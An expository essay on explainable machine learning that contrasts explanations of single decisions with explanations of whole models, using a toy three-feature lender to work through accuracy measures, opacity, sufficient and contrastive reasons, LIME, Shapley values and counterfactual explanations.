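# Explaining single decisions and explaining whole models in machine learning, and how far predictive accuracy can justify trust

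## What is being explained, and how accuracy is measured

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to past examples and that people then apply to new cases. Banks use these models to sort loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. Some models are so large that nobody can follow their workings, and owners keep others secret. The people who act on the outputs or are affected by them therefore often cannot see how the model produced them. Researchers in explainable AI try to provide that explanation.

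A case-level explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. A system-level explanation is an account of how the model behaves over all its inputs. Some people hold that neither is necessary, because predicting well in proper tests is enough to justify trusting a model. Which kind of explanation a situation calls for, if any, depends a good deal on who is asking and what they plan to do with the answer.

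### A toy lender

Take a lender that knows three things about each applicant, each of them a yes or a no:

- A: steady income
- B: no missed payments
- C: long residence at the same address

It approves an applicant if and only if A and at least one of B and C hold. Three yes/no features allow eight kinds of applicant, and the rule approves three of them. Applicant K has a steady income but has missed payments and moved recently. K has A but neither B nor C, so the lender refuses K.

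Real lenders use far more information than this. The toy example is useful because its rule is visible, so anyone can check a proposed explanation against what the lender does.

### Fitting and testing

Nobody need have written the lender's rule by hand. In supervised learning, the procedure that Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out, researchers start from labelled examples. Each example pairs an instance $x$ (here, a past borrower's three answers) with a label $y$ (whether that borrower repaid). The researchers fix a class of candidate functions and a loss function, which puts a number on each error. The simplest loss charges 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. A learning algorithm then looks for the candidate $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

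$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

With three yes/no features there are only 256 possible rules, and a computer could try every one. A neural network is a function made of many small units joined by connections with numerical weights, and there are far too many possible combinations of weights to try. The algorithm instead starts from some initial weights and changes them step by step to reduce the loss.

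A low training loss does not by itself show that a model will predict new cases well. A function that only stored the training cases and their labels would score perfectly on them and be useless for the next applicant. Researchers therefore keep a separate test set out of training and use it to measure the trained model's held-out accuracy, which is the share of test cases it predicts correctly. If the accuracy is high, they usually put the model to use. Otherwise, they change the settings and train again.

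Suppose the lender tests its rule on 1,000 past loans that were not in the training set, and that 100 of these loans ended in default. A refusal counts as a prediction of default.

| | Borrower defaulted | Borrower repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Rule refuses | 60 | 90 |
| Rule approves | 40 | 810 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the rule classifies correctly, which is (60 + 810) / 1,000, or 87%. Sensitivity is the share of the cases of interest (defaults here, or patients with the disease in a hospital) that the rule flags, which is 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of the remaining cases that the rule does not flag, which is 810 of 900, or 90%.

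These measures can differ widely. A lender that approved everybody would be right about the 900 good loans and wrong about the 100 bad ones. Its accuracy would be 90%, higher than the rule's, but its sensitivity would be zero. When one outcome is rare, accuracy alone is therefore nearly uninformative. It also doesn't distinguish missed defaults, which harm the lender, from mistaken refusals, which harm the applicant.

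According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), "accuracy" usually refers to mistakes on data similar to the training data, and it is not always the best measure of good decision-making from a policy standpoint. A lender wants to know how reliable a model is, meaning how often it tends to be right under the conditions in which people use it. Reliability has to be inferred from the test score, and that inference can be wrong.

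One reason it can fail is that a test score measures only whether the outputs were right, not how the model got them. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call these the "what" and the "how" of a prediction in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Their example is a program that recognises cars in photographs. If most of the cars in the data have highways behind them, the program can respond to the road and still score well on test photographs of the same kind.

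### Opacity, complexity and secrecy

Anyone who has read the toy lender's rule can work out K's refusal by hand. The rule is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough in form that people can read its workings directly. A model is opaque if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Opaque models are popularly called "black boxes". *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) explains that we can see what goes into a black box and what comes out, but not why the model produces those outputs.

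Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, everything that bears on whether to believe the result). Müller then distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks this knowledge. Opacity is "shallow" if the bank could find out why it refused K but declines to say, "standard" black-box opacity if the bank's own analysts cannot tell either, and "deep" if no expert could remove it even with the best efforts. A duty to disclose would end shallow opacity at once, but it would achieve much less where the bank has no intelligible explanation to give.

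In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) makes a similar distinction about models. A black box may be too complicated for people to understand, or proprietary, or both. Her example of a model that is secret but not very complicated is COMPAS, a risk score used in US bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors and its formula is a trade secret, but its documentation indicates that people could understand the model if the owner published it. Rudin reports that a list of three rules has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, so the secret formula does not seem to provide extra accuracy, at least on those data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors.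 It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

Some models are opaque even to their makers. The designers of a neural network can inspect every weight, but Stein and Raidl point out that the designers do not know which real-world patterns the fitted function encodes ("prediction opacity") and may not understand how training arrived at it ("learning opacity"). Both kinds of opacity would remain if a secret network were published.

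Complexity is the usual cause of this, but it is a separate property. Rudin describes a credit model made of hundreds of conditions joined by "or": refuse if the credit history is too short and there is a bad past trade, or if there are at least four bad past trades, and so on. The full model could fill pages, but a refused applicant needs to see only one condition that applied to her, because that condition is enough for refusal whatever else is in her file. It is also unclear what should count as simple. Simplicity could be judged by the number and type of assumptions behind a model, but *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) notes that those assumptions can be hard to recognise and evaluate, and concludes that complexity does not inherently limit the understanding a model can provide.

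A lender that cannot explain its network can still disclose what it built the network to predict and which data it used. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues that such disclosures allow meaningful scrutiny by outsiders even when a model is opaque.

### Explanation, justification and warrant

K's "why?" can be at least three questions. K may be asking how the refusal came about, which calls for an explanation, or whether it is right or acceptable to act on, which calls for a justification. Someone might also ask what entitles the loan officer to rely on the lender's rule, which is a question about warrant.

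Writers agree that explanation and justification differ, but they draw the line in different places. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports definitions in which explanation answers "how did the system arrive at the prediction?" and justification answers "why should we believe the prediction is correct?". *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) gives more demanding legal definitions, in which an explanation identifies the main factors behind a decision and a justification also shows why the decision is right and just. K's refusal could be justified in the first sense but not the second. Perhaps K would have defaulted, but it may still be unfair to count a recent move against anyone.

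Papers also disagree about whether a justification must contain an explanation. *The Case Against Explainability* says it must. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) says a justification gives the reason why a decision is good and need not describe the actual process of deciding. The looser definition seems safer to keep in mind for machine-learning models, because it warns that a good reason for a decision may not describe how the model reached it. The loan officer might tell K that missed payments are a sign of trouble, and K may well accept this as a respectable reason for caution. But this lender approves people with missed payments whenever A and C hold, so the officer has defended the refusal without correctly describing how it came about.

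The terms in this field are not used consistently. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, report an earlier review that used "transparency" for how a system reached its answer and "justification" for why the answer is good. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) applies "justification" to the use of the model itself. The word can therefore refer to justifying K's refusal or to justifying having this rule at all, and doing one does not guarantee doing the other.

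As a technical term, "warrant" comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's layout of an argument, which *Record Sufficiency* (2026) applies to records of decisions. Someone makes a claim and offers data for it, the warrant justifies the step from data to claim, and backing supports the warrant. In K's case, the claim is that K is a bad risk, and the data are the three answers. The warrant would be something like "people with a steady income, missed payments and a recent move often default", and the backing would be the repayment records that support this.

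A person's warrant is whatever entitles that person to rely on an output or a model. It might come from understanding the model's rule or from the model's record in tests, and a person can have one without the other. A loan officer who has never seen the rule may be entitled to rely on it because it has tested well, while a colleague who has memorized it may not know whether it predicts repayment.

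### Swartout's standard

An older expectation was that a program should be able to defend its advice. In *XPLAIN*, William Swartout (1983) stated it for expert systems, programs that hold an expert's rules and methods explicitly. His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, built at MIT to recommend doses of a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. Swartout took his standard from human consultation, where a physician may ask a specialist whether some factor was considered, and expects the specialist to show that sound medical principles led to the answer. He argued that a consulting program must likewise explain what it is doing and justify it, by explaining why its actions are reasonable under the principles of its domain.

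The existing Advisor fell short of this. It could translate its own code into English and report that, if the patient's serum calcium was above 10, it set a reduction factor to 0.75. In informal trials in the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud. A translation of the code could answer their questions about the program's methods, but not questions like "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" The reason in the calcium case is that high calcium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace. Digitalis does too, and the two together can bring on a dangerous rhythm. The programmers had relied on that knowledge, but the program ran correctly without it. Swartout compared this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

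Swartout's remedy was to have a second program write the Advisor. This program combined a "domain model" of medical facts and causes with "domain principles", such as reducing the dose when a finding makes the drug more dangerous, and recorded each step. When a physician typed "why?", the system answered from that record. Swartout hoped that such answers would also help users notice when a program was being used beyond its competence.

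A fitted model has no such record to keep. If the toy lender's rule came from a search over 256 candidates, it was chosen because it had the lowest average loss, and nobody reasoned from the causes of default to the rule. Someone can add an economic explanation afterwards, but that explanation needs its own evidence. Swartout's cake example also supports a reply he did not intend, since the cake comes out well whether or not the cook knows any chemistry.

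### Who is asking

Swartout mainly had physicians in mind. The lender's audience is more mixed. K wants to know about one refusal. Müller argues that a person who is refused credit and asks "why?" wants to know both what caused the decision and what reasons would justify it. K may also want to know what to change before applying again.

The loan officer has to answer K and combine the output with facts that the rule leaves out, which is hard without knowing what the rule includes. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to add this themselves, and many may not know that. An officer who has not seen the lender's rule has a similar problem when K brings in a letter from an employer, because the officer may not know that the rule has already counted steady income in K's favour.

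A developer looks for faults, such as a rule that depends on some accident of the training data, and will usually need many cases to find one. A regulator has to decide whether the lender may use the rule at all, and K's file is only one piece of evidence for that decision. Members of the public mostly never see the model or the file. They are concerned with whether institutions should decide about people this way. Müller treats this as a question of democratic legitimacy, and perhaps a more urgent one when even the experts cannot say how the system works.

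## One decision or the whole model: what the distinction means

A case-level explanation accounts for a model $f$'s output $f(x)$ on a single input $x$, so it requires both the model and that applicant's answers. A system-level explanation requires only $f$, but it has to hold for every possible applicant. For the toy lender, "K has missed payments and has moved recently, and that is enough for a refusal" is case-level, while "The lender approves people who have a steady income and at least one of the other two" is system-level. Most papers call these explanations "local" and "global". In practice, the boundary is slightly blurred. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021), a survey of methods, counts a method as local if it explains one instance "or group of nearby instances", so an account of how the lender treats everyone with missed payments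 would fall somewhere between the two.

### Before and after the decision

The version of the distinction that lawyers argue about comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, who were asking what European data protection law obliges companies to explain. They separate explanations of "system functionality" (the general logic of a system, its purpose and the consequences to expect) from explanations of "specific decisions" (the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result). They also separate explanations that come before a decision from those that come after it. Applied to the toy lender, this gives four cells:

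| | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| System functionality | Which three things the lender looks at, how they combine, what a refusal leads to | The same account |
| Specific decision | Normally unavailable | K's three answers and how they produced the refusal |

According to Wachter and colleagues, the bottom left cell is logically empty because nobody can know the reasons for a decision before it is made. They make an exception for simple models that their owners fully disclose, since people can in principle use these to predict the reasons for a particular decision.

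Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, think that the exception covers nearly every case. Once trained, nearly all models give the same output for the same input. The same rule applies to K as to everyone else, so the model and K's data together determine the result, whether or not the lender has announced it.

This seems right for a rule that people can read. K could look up the toy lender's rule the night before applying and write out the explanation of the refusal in advance. If the lender published a neural network instead, K could run the numbers and learn the outcome early, but would still have no reason for it. Wachter and colleagues present this as a matter of timing, but it seems to depend more on how readable the model is.

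Selbst and Powles are less convincing when they object that feature weights do not belong under "specific decisions". A linear model adds up weighted answers, so each weight multiplied by K's own answer is a contribution to K's score. That contribution differs from one applicant to the next, even though the weights are the same for everybody.

### The model or the whole procedure

"System" can mean the model alone or everything that leads to the decision. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, one company computes a credit score, and lenders use it to set terms such as the interest rate. A full account of the scoring model would not explain the interest rate.

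Suppose the toy lender switches to a model that outputs a probability of default, and a manager refuses anyone above 20%. The model gives K 22%. An explanation of the model accounts for the 22%, but the refusal also depends on the manager's cut-off. With a cut-off of 25%, K would get the loan from the same model. If a clerk has put somebody else's missed payments in K's file, a faithful explanation of the model will include missed payments that K never had, and only checking how the file was put together will reveal the error. And if loan officers can override the model, even a complete explanation of it will be wrong about some of the decisions.

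Anyone who offers a system-level explanation therefore needs to specify which system they are explaining, because a regulator who has examined only the model has not yet examined the cut-off or the override policy.

### Two neighbouring distinctions

The scope of an explanation, whether one decision or the whole model, does not depend on its source, though people easily confuse the two. Some models are interpretable by design, while others need a separate method to produce a post hoc explanation after training. Someone with a small decision tree can follow one applicant's path or take in the whole tree. For an opaque model, a post hoc method can target one output, as the widely used LIME and Shapley values do, or the whole model, as a simpler surrogate model does.

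The older phrase "case-based explanation" means explaining an output by pointing to similar past cases, as when a loan officer tells K, "we turned down four other people with missed payments and a recent move." The officer's remark is also case-level, because it is about K's refusal, but a case-level explanation need not mention any other applicant. Examples can also help to describe a whole model. Carrillo and colleagues list one example-based method, Prototype and Criticism, as usable for explaining both single decisions and whole models.

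### Sufficient reasons

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, make the distinction precise enough to prove theorems about. They work with models that take $n$ yes/no features and give a yes/no output, as the toy lender does. A set of features $S$ is a *local sufficient reason* for the output on $x$ if holding those features at their values in $x$ settles the output, whatever the other features are:

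$$\forall z \in \mathbb{F}: \quad f(x_S;\, z_{\bar{S}}) = f(x)$$

Here $\mathbb{F}$ is the set of all possible inputs, $\bar{S}$ is the set of features outside $S$, and $(x_S; z_{\bar{S}})$ is the input whose features in $S$ come from $x$ and whose other features come from $z$.

For K, $x$ is "A yes, B no, C no" and $f(x)$ is a refusal. If B and C stay at "no", the lender refuses with or without a steady income. So {B, C} is a local sufficient reason, and it rightly leaves out K's steady income. Both B and C are needed, because if either were free to vary, K could have it and get the loan.

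A *global sufficient reason* has to pass the same test for every input at once:

$$\forall x, z \in \mathbb{F}: \quad f(x_S;\, z_{\bar{S}}) = f(x)$$

{B, C} fails this test because an applicant with A and B gets a loan but would lose it if A changed, even with B and C unchanged. {A, B} fails because K, who is refused, would be approved if C changed, and {A, C} fails because K would also be approved if B changed instead. The toy lender's only global sufficient reason is {A, B, C}.

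A global sufficient reason explains less than its name suggests, because it lists the features that can ever matter but not how they combine. Of the 256 possible rules for three yes/no features, 218 have {A, B, C} as their only global sufficient reason, including the rule that approves exactly the people this lender refuses. The list is useful mainly for showing which features never matter. Bassan, Amir and Katz give the example of protected characteristics such as gender. If the list omits gender, changing that entry never changes any decision, which a regulator would want to know.

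Other papers use the same terms differently. In *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025), a global sufficient reason for an outcome is a condition that guarantees the outcome for every input that meets it. By that definition, "no steady income" is a global sufficient reason for refusal, although the set {A} fails the test of Bassan, Amir and Katz. *Why this and not that?* (2025) notes the same ambiguity in "global", which may describe an explanation that works for any instance that fits it or an explanation of the entire classifier. In the first sense, K's explanation is global, since nobody who lacks both B and C gets a loan.

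### Contrastive reasons and hitting sets

K may care more about what would have led to a different answer. A *contrastive reason* is a set of features that can flip the output if they change while everything else stays put. In the notation of Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*:

$$\exists z \in \mathbb{F}: \quad f(z_S;\, x_{\bar{S}}) \neq f(x)$$

K's smallest contrastive reasons are {B} and {C}, because either change alone would bring an approval.

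Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that the smallest global sufficient reason is the smallest hitting set for the contrastive reasons of all possible applicants. A hitting set shares at least one member with each of those reasons. In the toy lender, K contributes {B} and {C}, so the hitting set must include both B and C. An applicant with no missed payments but no steady income is one change away from approval and contributes {A}. The smallest hitting set is therefore {A, B, C}, which agrees with the direct check.

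A similar result, with the roles reversed, holds for a global contrastive reason, a set of features whose change could flip the decision for every applicant. Such a set must share at least one feature with every local sufficient reason. K's {B, C} is one local sufficient reason, and {A} is another, since the lack of a steady income is enough for refusal. The smallest sets that share a feature with each of them are {A, B} and {A, C}.

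So the toy lender has two smallest global contrastive reasons, but it has only one minimal global sufficient reason, and Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that the same is true of every model of this kind. With yes/no features it is easy to see why. Suppose that changing several features together flips a decision. Make the changes one at a time, and at some step a single feature does the flipping, so that feature on its own is a contrastive reason for somebody. The features that can do this make up the global sufficient reason, and there is no choice about which to include. (A small numerical illustration in the paper gives {2, 4} as the answer for three sets that {1, 4} would hit just as well, so it cannot describe a real model.)

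A single decision can have very many minimal sufficient reasons. Bassan, Amir and Katz use a model that says "yes" if at least half the features are "yes". With 20 features, an input whose features are all "yes" has 184,756 minimal sufficient reasons, one for each way of choosing ten features out of twenty.

### How hard the reasons are to find

People generally prefer short explanations, so Bassan, Amir and Katz ask how much work it takes to find the smallest sufficient reason.

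| Model | Smallest reason for one decision | Smallest reason for the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which computer scientists treat as manageable. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most researchers doubt that one exists. $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems are probably harder still. So in a linear model, the smallest reason is harder to find for the whole model than for one decision, while in trees and networks it is harder to find for one decision.

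A linear model adds up weighted feature values and compares the total with a cut-off. To explain the decision for one applicant, a program can rank the features by how far changing each could push the total towards the opposite decision, then fix them in that order until the remaining features can't reverse it. To explain the whole model, it has to find out whether each feature could change the decision for at least one possible applicant. If the weights are whole numbers, a feature with a weight of 1 matters only if some combination of the other weights adds up to exactly one point less than the cut-off. Looking for such a combination is the subset sum problem, a classic hard problem.

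For a decision tree, a program can test a proposed global reason by comparing pairs of leaves (the end points, which hold the outputs). A tree with 4,096 leaves has about 8.4 million pairs, which a computer can check quickly. There is only one minimal global reason, so the program can drop features one by one in any order and reach the same answer. For a single decision, the order affects the answer, and finding the smallest reason may require trying an exponential number of combinations.

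In a neural network, even checking a single proposed set is coNP-complete. The number of checks the global search needs grows in proportion to the number of features, and tools for verifying networks might be able to handle that many. The search for one decision can need exponentially many checks.

These results describe the worst case. Many actual trees will be easy, and K's reason takes a minute to find by hand. The results also cover only one family of explanations, and even within that family, which level is harder can change. For a network, deciding whether a given feature is necessary for the output is easy for one input and hard for all inputs together, which reverses the result for smallest reasons. Counting how often the output stays the same when the other features vary is equally hard at both levels. Finally, the results measure computing time rather than human effort, and a list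 of 300 features that a computer finds in a second might not help anyone.

Bassan, Huang and Katz acknowledge that strict global reasons often include nearly every feature. They loosen the definition so that a set of features counts as a reason if it preserves the output with probability at least $\delta$. For a global reason, they average this probability over all inputs. If all eight kinds of applicant to the toy lender are equally common, two applicants who match on steady income get the same decision 81% of the time. At $\delta = 0.8$, {A} alone is therefore a global reason, which is shorter than the full set of features. At $\delta = 0.85$, {A, B} and {A, C} both qualify, at 87.5% each, and neither still qualifies if a feature is removed, so the minimal global reason is no longer unique.

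The global version remains easier to compute. For K, fixing an extra feature can make the reason worse. A random applicant shares K's refusal with probability 5/8, but a random applicant with a steady income does so with probability only 1/4. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that the global average never drops like this. A program can therefore start with all the features and discard them one at a time until no more can go, and the result is sure to contain no unnecessary features. For one decision, the same search can stop while unnecessary features remain. If the probabilities are frequencies in a fixed dataset, the global search takes polynomial time for any model that is quick to run, while the local problem stays hard for neural networks. The guarantee then covers only the dataset, not all possible inputs.

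### Whether an account of the model explains each case

Carrillo and colleagues call it "straightforward" that anyone who can interpret a model as a whole can explain a single prediction. Selbst and Powles likewise argue that in many systems a complete system-level explanation "tells you everything about specific cases".

A single decision can be explained even when nobody can grasp the whole model. Suppose a decision tree applies twelve yes/no questions to each applicant, so that it has 4,096 leaves. Nobody could keep the whole tree in mind, but each decision follows from one path of twelve answers, which anyone with the tree and the applicant's file can trace.

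The claim holds for trees, though a path may include conditions that the decision doesn't depend on. If the toy lender's rule is written as a tree that tests income first, K's path reads "steady income, missed payments, recent move: refuse", as though the income had counted against K. A program can remove such conditions quickly, but finding the shortest reason is the NP-complete problem in the table.

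The claim is much weaker for a neural network. The complete list of weights describes the model faithfully, and anyone who has it can compute K's output, but they may be unable to check in any reasonable time whether a proposed set of features was sufficient for that output. Selbst and Powles could reply that a list of weights is not an explanation, since they require that the information let a person do something, such as contest the decision. That seems fair, but then the claim applies only to models that people can already read or that somebody has managed to explain.

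Most system-level explanations are also summaries, and a summary can be true of the model but wrong for a particular person. Selbst and Powles give the example of the average importance of each feature, which informs the typical applicant but explains nothing to outliers. "It mostly comes down to steady income" is a decent summary of the toy lender, at 81%, but K is an outlier who has a steady income, and the summary doesn't explain K's result.

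### Whether many cases add up to the model

Carrillo and colleagues also suggest working upwards, from individual instances to groups, then to parts of the model, and finally to the whole. With the toy lender this goes well. Four case-level reasons cover all eight kinds of applicant:

- no A: refuse
- neither B nor C: refuse
- A and B: approve
- A and C: approve

Together these reasons are the rule, but finding them all takes the right applicants. Suppose that everyone who has applied so far had a steady income, and that the lender gives each of them one reason. Those reasons cover five of the eight kinds of applicant. The other three kinds all lack a steady income, and the collected reasons don't determine which of them would get a loan. A lender that uses 30 yes/no features has over a billion possible kinds of applicant, and its files will contain very few of them.

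The hitting-set theorem gives an exact method for combining explanations of single decisions into an explanation of the whole model, but the method requires the contrastive reasons for every possible applicant and produces only a list of features.

Even when every decision has been explained, a reader still has to find the pattern. For example, a lender might approve anyone with at least ten yeses out of twenty. That rule describes the whole model. The minimal reasons for its approvals would be correct lists of ten features, but no single list would show that the model counts yeses. A reader would have to notice that the lists are all the same length and that any ten features will do.

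Averaging the individual explanations is quicker, but Carrillo and colleagues warn that opposite effects can cancel out. If a long residence raised the score of younger applicants and lowered that of older ones by the same amount, its average effect could be zero, and the summary would leave out a feature that had affected every decision.

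## Explaining a single decision

The sufficient reasons in the last section are exact, but a program searching for the shortest one in a large neural network might never finish, so developers mostly use quicker methods. Feature attribution methods, such as LIME and Shapley values, give each feature a number for its part in the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, and an example-based explanation points to past cases. K's refusal is a useful test for all of these methods because anyone can check the answer. K's missed payments and recent move were together enough for a refusal, and K would have got the loan if either had been different.

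### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The idea is that a model may be far too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. "Model-agnostic" means that the program only has to run the model and never looks inside it. To explain one output, the program takes these steps:

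1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, so that errors on close copies cost the most.

The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few features, and its coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, the program looks for the simple model $g$ that gives the lowest value of

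$$\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)$$

where $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, such as a ban on using more than ten words. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the real model $f$ near the input $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ records which pieces of the original it keeps, and $D$ is a distance. The width $\sigma$, which somebody has to choose, controls how quickly the weight falls as copies get further from the original.

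The toy lender has only eight kinds of applicant, so the program can try them all. Suppose each answer that differs from K's cuts an applicant's weight to a quarter. The best-fitting sum then gives K +0.36 for steady income, −0.64 for missed payments and −0.64 for the recent move. That seems about right, since the two numbers largest in size are for the two things that led to the rejection. Now suppose each differing answer only halves the weight. The numbers become +0.56, −0.44 and −0.44, and the largest is now for steady income, which counted in K's favour.

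Both calculations are correct. The wider neighbourhood gives more weight to applicants without a steady income, and since the lender refuses them all, steady income looks more important. But K asked about one refusal, and the ranking of the reasons for it depended on the width of the neighbourhood, which K will never be told.

The fitted sum is also only an approximation. With the narrower neighbourhood, it gives K a score of about 0.10, while the lender's actual output is 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that is faithful to it, and they suggest reporting how well the sum fits. They add that the way the program divides the input prevents it from explaining some behaviour. For example, if a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a list of patches cannot explain why.

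### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between this output and an average one. For a model with $n$ features, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

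where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ have K's values and the others vary across some reference group. In other words, the program fills in K's answers one at a time, notes how the average output changes at each step, and then averages over every order in which it could have filled them in.

Suppose the reference group contains all eight kinds of applicant in equal numbers. The lender approves three of the eight kinds, so the base rate is 3/8.

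| K's answers filled in | Share approved |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| A (steady income) | 3/4 |
| B (missed payments) | 1/4 |
| C (recent move) | 1/4 |
| A and B | 1/2 |
| A and C | 1/2 |
| B and C | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 |

With three features, the weights in the formula are 1/3 when no other answers or both other answers are already in place, and 1/6 when exactly one is. For A this gives

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{3}{4}-\tfrac{3}{8}\right) + \tfrac{1}{6}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{6}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0-0) = +\tfrac{5}{24}$$

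and for B

$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}-\tfrac{3}{8}\right) + \tfrac{1}{6}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{3}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{6}\left(0-\tfrac{1}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(0-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = -\tfrac{7}{24}$$

C plays the same part in the rule as B and also gets −7/24. Adding the shares to the average gives 3/8 + 5/24 − 7/24 − 7/24 = 0, which is the lender's output for K. The shares always add up to the output minus the average, a property called completeness.

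If the reference group is instead people with a steady income, perhaps because the lender advertises only to them, the base rate rises to 3/4. Filling in K's steady income then changes nothing, so A gets 0, while B and C get −3/8 each. K's steady income no longer counts in K's favour, even though the lender's rule hasn't changed.

A program can also compare K with one particular person. If that person has missed payments, a recent move and no steady income, the lender refuses them too. Replacing their answers with K's one at a time never leads to an approval, so all three features get 0. This is correct, because there is no difference in outcome to divide up, but it is useless to K.

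A further choice is how to define leaving a feature out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two definitions. The "marginal" value substitutes other people's answers regardless of the answers already in place. The "conditional" value averages only over people who share those answers. The two values agree only when the features are statistically independent.

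Suppose the application form also asks about phone contracts. The lender ignores the answer, but the applicants with contracts are exactly those without missed payments. The marginal definition gives the phone contract 0, because changing it never changes a decision. The conditional definition gives it the same share as missed payments, because knowing that K has no contract is enough to know that K has missed payments. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) cites earlier work that describes this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". The marginal definition seems clearly better for K's question of why this lender refused.

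The exact formula needs every combination of features, and the number of combinations doubles with each new feature, so programs estimate the result. KernelSHAP, one of the most widely used, tries a sample of the combinations and calculates the shares with a weighted regression. Patel used it on a model with 12 features, which have 4,096 combinations. For each person, KernelSHAP sampled 1,500 combinations and replaced the features left out of each one with values from 40 real people. Each explanation took about two and a half seconds.

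### Counterfactual explanations

Someone who wants to know what would have made the difference can ask for that directly. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 to explain an output by finding the closest input that would have received a different one. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, set out the optimisation:

$$\underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \max_{\lambda} \;\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_{j} \frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{\mathrm{MAD}_j}$$

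Here $x$ is K's application, $y'$ is the output K wanted, and $x'$ is the altered application the program seeks. The term with $\lambda$ penalises any $x'$ that fails to produce $y'$, and raising $\lambda$ increases this penalty until only changes that produce $y'$ are left. The distance $d$ favours small changes. It divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of people's values from the median, so a £1,000 difference in income counts for less where incomes vary a lot.

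This distance doesn't suit the toy lender because when more than half the applicants give the same answer to a yes/no question, the MAD for that question is 0 and the formula divides by zero. The obvious replacement is to count changed answers. K's closest counterfactuals are then "no missed payments" and "long residence", each one change away, and the mathematics gives no reason to choose one over the other.

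So somebody has to decide which to report. K can lengthen a short residence by waiting but can't undo a missed payment, so the choice affects K's recourse. A different distance measure might break the tie, but then whoever picks the measure would be making the choice. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* notes that people dispute whether a sensible measure of similarity can be defined, and that what counts as similar may depend on the context.

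Ordinary data can produce many more candidate counterfactuals. Keane and Smyth give the example of a loan system that could produce a separate one for every $10 of extra salary. They want counterfactuals to be sparse, with few features changed, and plausible, which rules out telling applicants that they would get the loan if they earned a million dollars. They illustrate this with an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. For a man who is over the limit after six drinks in an hour, a good counterfactual is the same man having those drinks over an hour and a half, which would put him under. A bad one is a woman with a full stomach who has had slightly more to drink over three hours. She is also under the limit, but nobody could tell which of the four differences between them was responsible.

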